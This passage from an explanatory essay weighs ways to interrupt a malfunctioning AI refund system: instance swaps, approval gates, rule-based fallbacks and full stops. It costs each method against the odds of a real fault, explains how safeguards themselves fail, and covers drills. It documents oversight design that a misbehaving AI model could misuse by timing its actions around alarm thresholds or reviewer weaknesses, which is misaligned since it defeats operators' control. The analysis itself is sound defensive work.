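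A fallback can also work in a test and then fail under a full load or when it runs for much longer than planned. The fixed rules hold back 180 claims an hour. If the retailer sends these to its three reviewers, who can together decide 90 an hour, the queue grows by 90 an hour. If it saves them for the main system, a full day on the rules leaves 4,320 claims waiting, which would take 36 hours to clear with 20% spare capacity.

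The problem is worse when many organisations share the same fallback. Suppose four equally large AI providers each use 80% of their capacity. If a government orders one to shut down and its customers spread evenly across the other three, each of those would need 107% of its capacity, and all three may fail. If the government instead orders that provider to halve its service, the others would run at 93% and could probably cope. A gradual reduction also gives them time to add machines. Google had a similar problem on a smaller scale in London, where redirected work overloaded neighbouring data centres.

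Backups that customers arrange separately may not be enough if everyone's backup is the same. This is a strong argument for making the optional parts of the AI Kill Switch Act compulsory.

### Restrictions that nobody lifts

Reduced modes can also last too long, because whoever restores the refund system takes the blame if the fault returns, while customers bear the cost of leaving it restricted, $2 at a time. Keeping a healthy system on fixed rules costs $360 an hour, so eight hours and twenty minutes costs $3,000, as much as an hour of the fault. A week would cost more than $60,000.

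People may also adapt to the reduced mode. Customers learn not to claim more than $40, managers move the reviewers to other work, and the number of complaints falls even though the service hasn't improved. The young people who gave up their pumps' automatic mode adapted in a similar way, and a technical repair could then help them only if they chose to try that mode again.

An end time makes this less likely. The retailer could let each restriction run for four hours, after which a named supervisor has to either start the tests for returning to normal or renew the restriction and record why. For a refund system, the restriction could end automatically if the tests succeed and nobody objects. Where a fault could injure someone, the end time should only trigger a review, and the restriction should stay until a person with authority has checked the evidence and lifted it.

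## The methods compared on one case

When an alarm goes off, the supervisor of the refund system has little time to choose among these methods, so it helps to have compared their expected costs in advance. If a method costs C to use for the first hour and prevents a share r of the loss L, its expected cost is

C + p × (1 − r) × L,

where p is the probability that the fault is real.

The following figures are also invented. The approval gate prevents 60% of the loss and costs $120 an hour in reviewers' time. Claims wait less than a minute for a reviewer, which is too short to count as a delay. A swap to a fresh copy costs $40 and removes the fault half the time. The fallback is the set of fixed rules that decide 70% of claims.

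The first two columns of results assume the usual loss of $3,000 an hour. The chance of a real fault is 16% in the first column, after one alarm, and 97% in the second, after two independent alarms. The last column assumes that a fault would cost $100,000 an hour and that 5% of that loss would still occur under the fixed rules.

| Choice | 16% chance of a fault | 97% chance of a fault | 97% chance, larger loss |
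|---|---|---|---|
| Swap to a fresh copy | 40 + 50% × 480 = $280 | 40 + 50% × 2,910 = $1,495 | 40 + 50% × 97,000 = $48,540 |
| Approval gate | 120 + 40% × 480 = $312 | 120 + 40% × 2,910 = $1,284 | 120 + 40% × 97,000 = $38,920 |
| Fallback to fixed rules | $360 | $360 | 360 + 5% × 97,000 = $5,210 |
| No action | 16% × 3,000 = $480 | 97% × 3,000 = $2,910 | 97% × 100,000 = $97,000 |
| Full stop | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |

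### What changes the order

After one alarm, the fault costs $480 on average, so no interruption can be worth more than that. The swap ranks first because it costs so little, even though it fails half the time. After two alarms, the loss a method fails to prevent matters more than the cost of using it. The swap and the gate both leave more than $1,000 of expected loss, while the fallback leaves none.

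With these figures, doing nothing is cheapest when the chance of a fault is below about 3%, the swap is cheapest between 3% and 21%, and the fallback is cheapest above that. The gate is never the cheapest option. A full stop costs less than doing nothing when the chance of a fault is above 40%, but it costs less than the gate only above 90%. The 40% threshold is therefore right only for a retailer with no other way to interrupt the system.

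The ranking of the methods after one alarm changes easily with the assumptions. If a fresh copy removes the fault less than 43% of the time, the gate is cheaper than the swap. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of bad claims, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the gate costs $535, more than doing nothing. The $40 cap on refunds would cost $300 at any probability, less than the fallback, but only because all the bad claims in this example are for more than $40.

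The full stop is cheapest in the last column because the fallback still lets through 5% of a very large loss. When the chance of a fault is 97%, the fallback can let through up to 29% of a loss of $3,000 an hour before a full stop becomes cheaper, but less than 1% of a loss of $100,000 an hour. At the higher rate, the fallback would cost $1,160 after a single alarm, almost as much as the $1,200 for a stop. An operator whose system can do damage that fast should be prepared to stop it on one alarm.

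### What the table leaves out

These costs are averages, and an average can hide a very bad outcome. The swap's $280 combines a 92% chance of paying $40 with an 8% chance of paying $3,040 when the fault is real and the fresh copy has it too. The fallback costs $360 every time. A retailer can afford either. But if the harm were a serious injury instead of a $3,000 loss, savings on other alarms could not make up for it.

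The table also counts every delayed claim as $2. The fixed rules hold back unusual claims, so the same kinds of customers, such as those whose parcels got lost, wait every time. If ten of the 180 customers miss a bill and pay a $35 fee, the fallback costs $710 instead of $360. That is more than doing nothing would cost after one alarm, but the fees wouldn't appear in the retailer's accounts.

The percentages are based on the assumption that faults are accidental, but an attacker chooses what to do. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a paper on security at nuclear sites, Bunn (2004) points out that a guard force able to defeat three attackers may be hopeless against ten. Likewise, the gate's 60% applies only to the kind of bad claim that reviewers have seen before. A fraudster who learns what reviewers look for can lower that percentage.

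Nobody knows the probabilities exactly, so suppose the chance of a fault after one alarm could be anything from 5% to 30%. The swap would cost at most $130 more than the best choice, the gate at most $120 more, and the fallback at most $245 more. The gate is never the cheapest, but it is a reasonable choice for a cautious operator because its maximum extra cost is the lowest.

The table covers only one hour, but a full stop leaves a backlog of 600 claims, which can delay customers for hours after the system restarts.

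### The order of use

The supervisor doesn't have to settle on one method. She can start with a cheap one and move to a more disruptive one as the evidence grows:

1. After the first alarm, swap to a fresh copy or turn on the gate.
2. After a second alarm from a different monitor, switch to the fixed rules.
3. If bad refunds continue under the fixed rules, stop the system.

Suppose the second monitor always detects a remaining fault after ten minutes and never raises a false alarm. If the supervisor starts with a swap, there is an 8% chance that the fault is real and remains. In that case, the retailer loses $500 in those ten minutes and pays $300 for 50 minutes of fallback. The expected cost is $40 + 8% × $800, or $104, compared with $280 for the swap alone. Starting with the gate costs about $100. The sequence is cheaper because the retailer pays for the fallback only when it probably needs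 it.

The second step makes sense even if the two monitors share many false alarms. If two alarms mean only a 27% chance of a fault, the fallback is still the cheapest choice and a full stop would waste money. For the third step, staff can count bad refunds. Once they are certain of the fault, a stop is cheaper than the fallback if the rules let through more than $840 in bad refunds an hour, or about 17 refunds of $50 each.

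The best evidence for trying the least disruptive step first comes from conventional software and is about two decades old. In *Microreboot*, Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues built an online auction site whose parts could restart separately. After a failure, a recovery program restarted the part that seemed responsible. If that didn't help, it restarted larger groups of parts, then the whole server process, then the operating system. It called a person if none of these restarts worked or if the same failure kept returning.

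Restarting one part usually took about half a second and made 78 requests fail on average. Restarting the server process took 19 seconds and made 3,917 fail. Fifty small restarts therefore made about as many requests fail as one large restart, so 49 of every 50 could be mistakes without making users worse off. Waiting to restart also made requests fail. In one test, 102 failed in the first second of delay, more than the average for a small restart.

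Small restarts were enough for 19 of the 26 kinds of fault that the researchers introduced, though some of those faults also left wrong data that people had to correct. Faults in the underlying layers needed a larger restart, and trying small ones first delayed it. An AI system is probably harder to fix this way, because a fresh copy has any flaw in the model's weights.

The delay also makes a gradual response unsuitable when damage builds quickly. At a loss of $100,000 an hour, swapping first and waiting ten minutes for a second alarm would cost about $1,730 on average, compared with $1,200 for stopping at the first alarm.

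The supervisor shouldn't keep swapping instances if the first swap fails. *Pilot Execution* (Li, Cai and Lou, 2026) describes an incident in HBase, a database that runs on many servers. One server crashed while reading a damaged log file. HBase moved that server's work to another, which read the same file and crashed too, and the cycle could continue until every server was down. A refund claim that makes one instance fail could make each replacement fail too.

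### How safeguards cause failures

The HBase incident supports the broader objection that every method in the sequence adds software and people that can fail and make matters worse, as Cloudflare's kill switch did.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made this objection in a different field. After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding protection can increase the risk it is supposed to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, explains Sagan's three reasons:

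- Common-mode error: one fault disables all the backups together.
- Shirking: each person checks less carefully because others are checking too.
- Overcompensation: people take more risks because they feel protected.

Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door.

All of these could happen at the retailer. A wrong price list could mislead both the AI system and the fixed rules. Managers might test updates less because they have a fallback, and busy staff might set the gate to approve whole classes of claims. Adding a second reviewer could even let more bad claims through if shirking is severe enough. Two reviewers who each independently catch 60% of bad claims would together catch 84%. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches less than about 37%, together they would catch less than the 60% that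 one reviewer catches alone.

An extra component can also do damage directly. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft rises from about 2.8% with two engines to about 3.9% with four, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the reduced risk of losing all power. Downer reports that Boeing used similar reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines.

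Amazon's experience challenges the retailer more directly, because it concerns fallbacks. According to AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Amazon's web servers around 2001 got delivery times from a cache, a store of recently used data. If the cache failed, they queried the main database. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The queries overwhelmed the database, the whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see delivery times.

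AWS now almost never uses fallbacks and prefers to make the main system more reliable. That approach suits a component that might stop responding, but it is less useful for an AI system that responds promptly but wrongly, because the operator needs someone or something else to make the decisions until the fault is fixed. The retailer still has to check what its fixed rules share with the rest of the business.

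If the fallback fails, the harm is limited, because the retailer can then stop the system, as it would have done without a fallback. The harm is much greater if the fallback makes other systems fail too. Suppose the fixed rules might overload a shared database and take down the whole online shop, at a cost of $20,000. After two alarms, the fallback would be better than a full stop only if this happened less than about one time in 23.

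Li and colleagues examined 75 recovery failures in eight widely used systems, including databases and file systems. Automatic recovery accounted for 61% of them and manual recovery for the rest. In 41% of cases the service became unavailable, and in 13% it lost data. Guo, McDirmid and colleagues warn in *Failure Recovery* that recovery software can spread a small failure from machine to machine until the whole service is down. They argue that designers of such software should first make sure it does no harm.

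The 75 cases show that recovery can do serious damage, but not how often it does. Li and colleagues searched reports of critical problems for words such as "recovery" and "retry", so the sample leaves out every recovery that worked. An operator can't conclude from these cases that a system would be safer without recovery software.

Bunn made a similar point in his reply to Sagan, using Sagan's model of shirking. In the model, a guard working alone is 75% effective, and each added guard makes every guard less effective. Bunn showed how much the result depends on the size and form of that reduction. The figures below follow from his assumptions if the guards fail independently.

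| Guards | Each added guard subtracts 15 percentage points | Each added guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each added guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless in the first version and almost perfect in the last. No public data showed which version was closer to the truth, so Bunn treated Sagan's paper as a warning rather than a case against more guards. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three reasons, but the simulation's results also depend on its assumptions.

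The retailer can at least work out how reliable its safeguards have to be. The monitor and the fallback together save 71 cents an hour. A one-hour outage caused by the safeguards themselves costs $1,200, so they are worth having only if they cause one less than once every ten weeks.

### Independence, simplicity and drills

One way to answer the objection is to make the safeguards fail independently of the main system. An identical backup can't protect against a design fault. On the Ariane 5 rocket's first flight, in June 1996, the guidance computer shut down because its software produced a number too large for it to handle. The backup ran the same software and also shut down, and the rocket broke apart.

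Backups with different designs do better, but Downer cites experiments in which they were less reliable than fully independent backups would have been. It also helps for backups to use different evidence, as it does for monitors.

Technically separate systems can fail together when the same people work on them. Downer describes an airliner whose three engines all failed because the same maintenance staff had left out the oil seals on each. AWS found that its services could fail together for reasons other than shared buildings and power. The retailer should therefore update the fixed rules and the AI system at different times, and have a second person check the changes if one engineer works on both.

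Another reply is that the mechanism that switches to a backup has to be simple enough to trust. Downer notes that engineers can't give every such mechanism its own backup, because that backup would need another mechanism to control it. Candea, in his doctoral thesis, also prefers simple recovery mechanisms to complex ones.

For the retailer, this is a reason to build either the gate or the swap as its first step, but not both. The sequence costs about $100 with either, so adding the second would save very little and create another way to fail. A fallback can be dangerous even when its code is simple. Amazon's did little more than query the database if the cache was down, but many servers would do this at once, and other systems used the same database.

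Realistic drills can reveal such problems before an emergency. AWS recommends using an essential fallback live as often as possible. The retailer could use its fixed rules to decide 5% of claims every day and pass any the rules can't settle straight to the AI system, so nobody has to wait. Staff would then notice within hours if the rules had stopped working, although the retailer would still need occasional drills at full load.

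Practice also prepares the people who carry out a recovery. In an account published by @Scale (2026), engineers who hold mandatory recovery drills say an incident would have been substantially worse if they hadn't tested their tools beforehand. This is their own judgement, and there is no comparable incident to check it against.

Li and colleagues propose rehearsing a recovery immediately before doing it. Their software, PILOT, runs the recovery steps on the live system but keeps any changes separate from real data. If the rehearsal fails, operators can change the plan. In tests on five systems, PILOT revealed 17 of 20 known recovery failures. It made recoveries of more than ten seconds about 18% longer. At that rate, a two-minute instance swap would delay three or four more refund claims.

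In the HBase incident, such a rehearsal would have exposed the damaged file before a second server crashed. But PILOT can't detect wrong results unless someone has written a check for them, so the retailer would still have to replay claims with known answers.

Drills can also measure shirking. Bunn recommends having people outside a guard force design mock attacks to find out how the force's size affects its performance. The retailer could ask someone other than the reviewers to plant bad claims, then have one reviewer check some of them and two check the others. If two reviewers catch no more than one does, the retailer should drop the second check and use that reviewer's time to shorten the queue.
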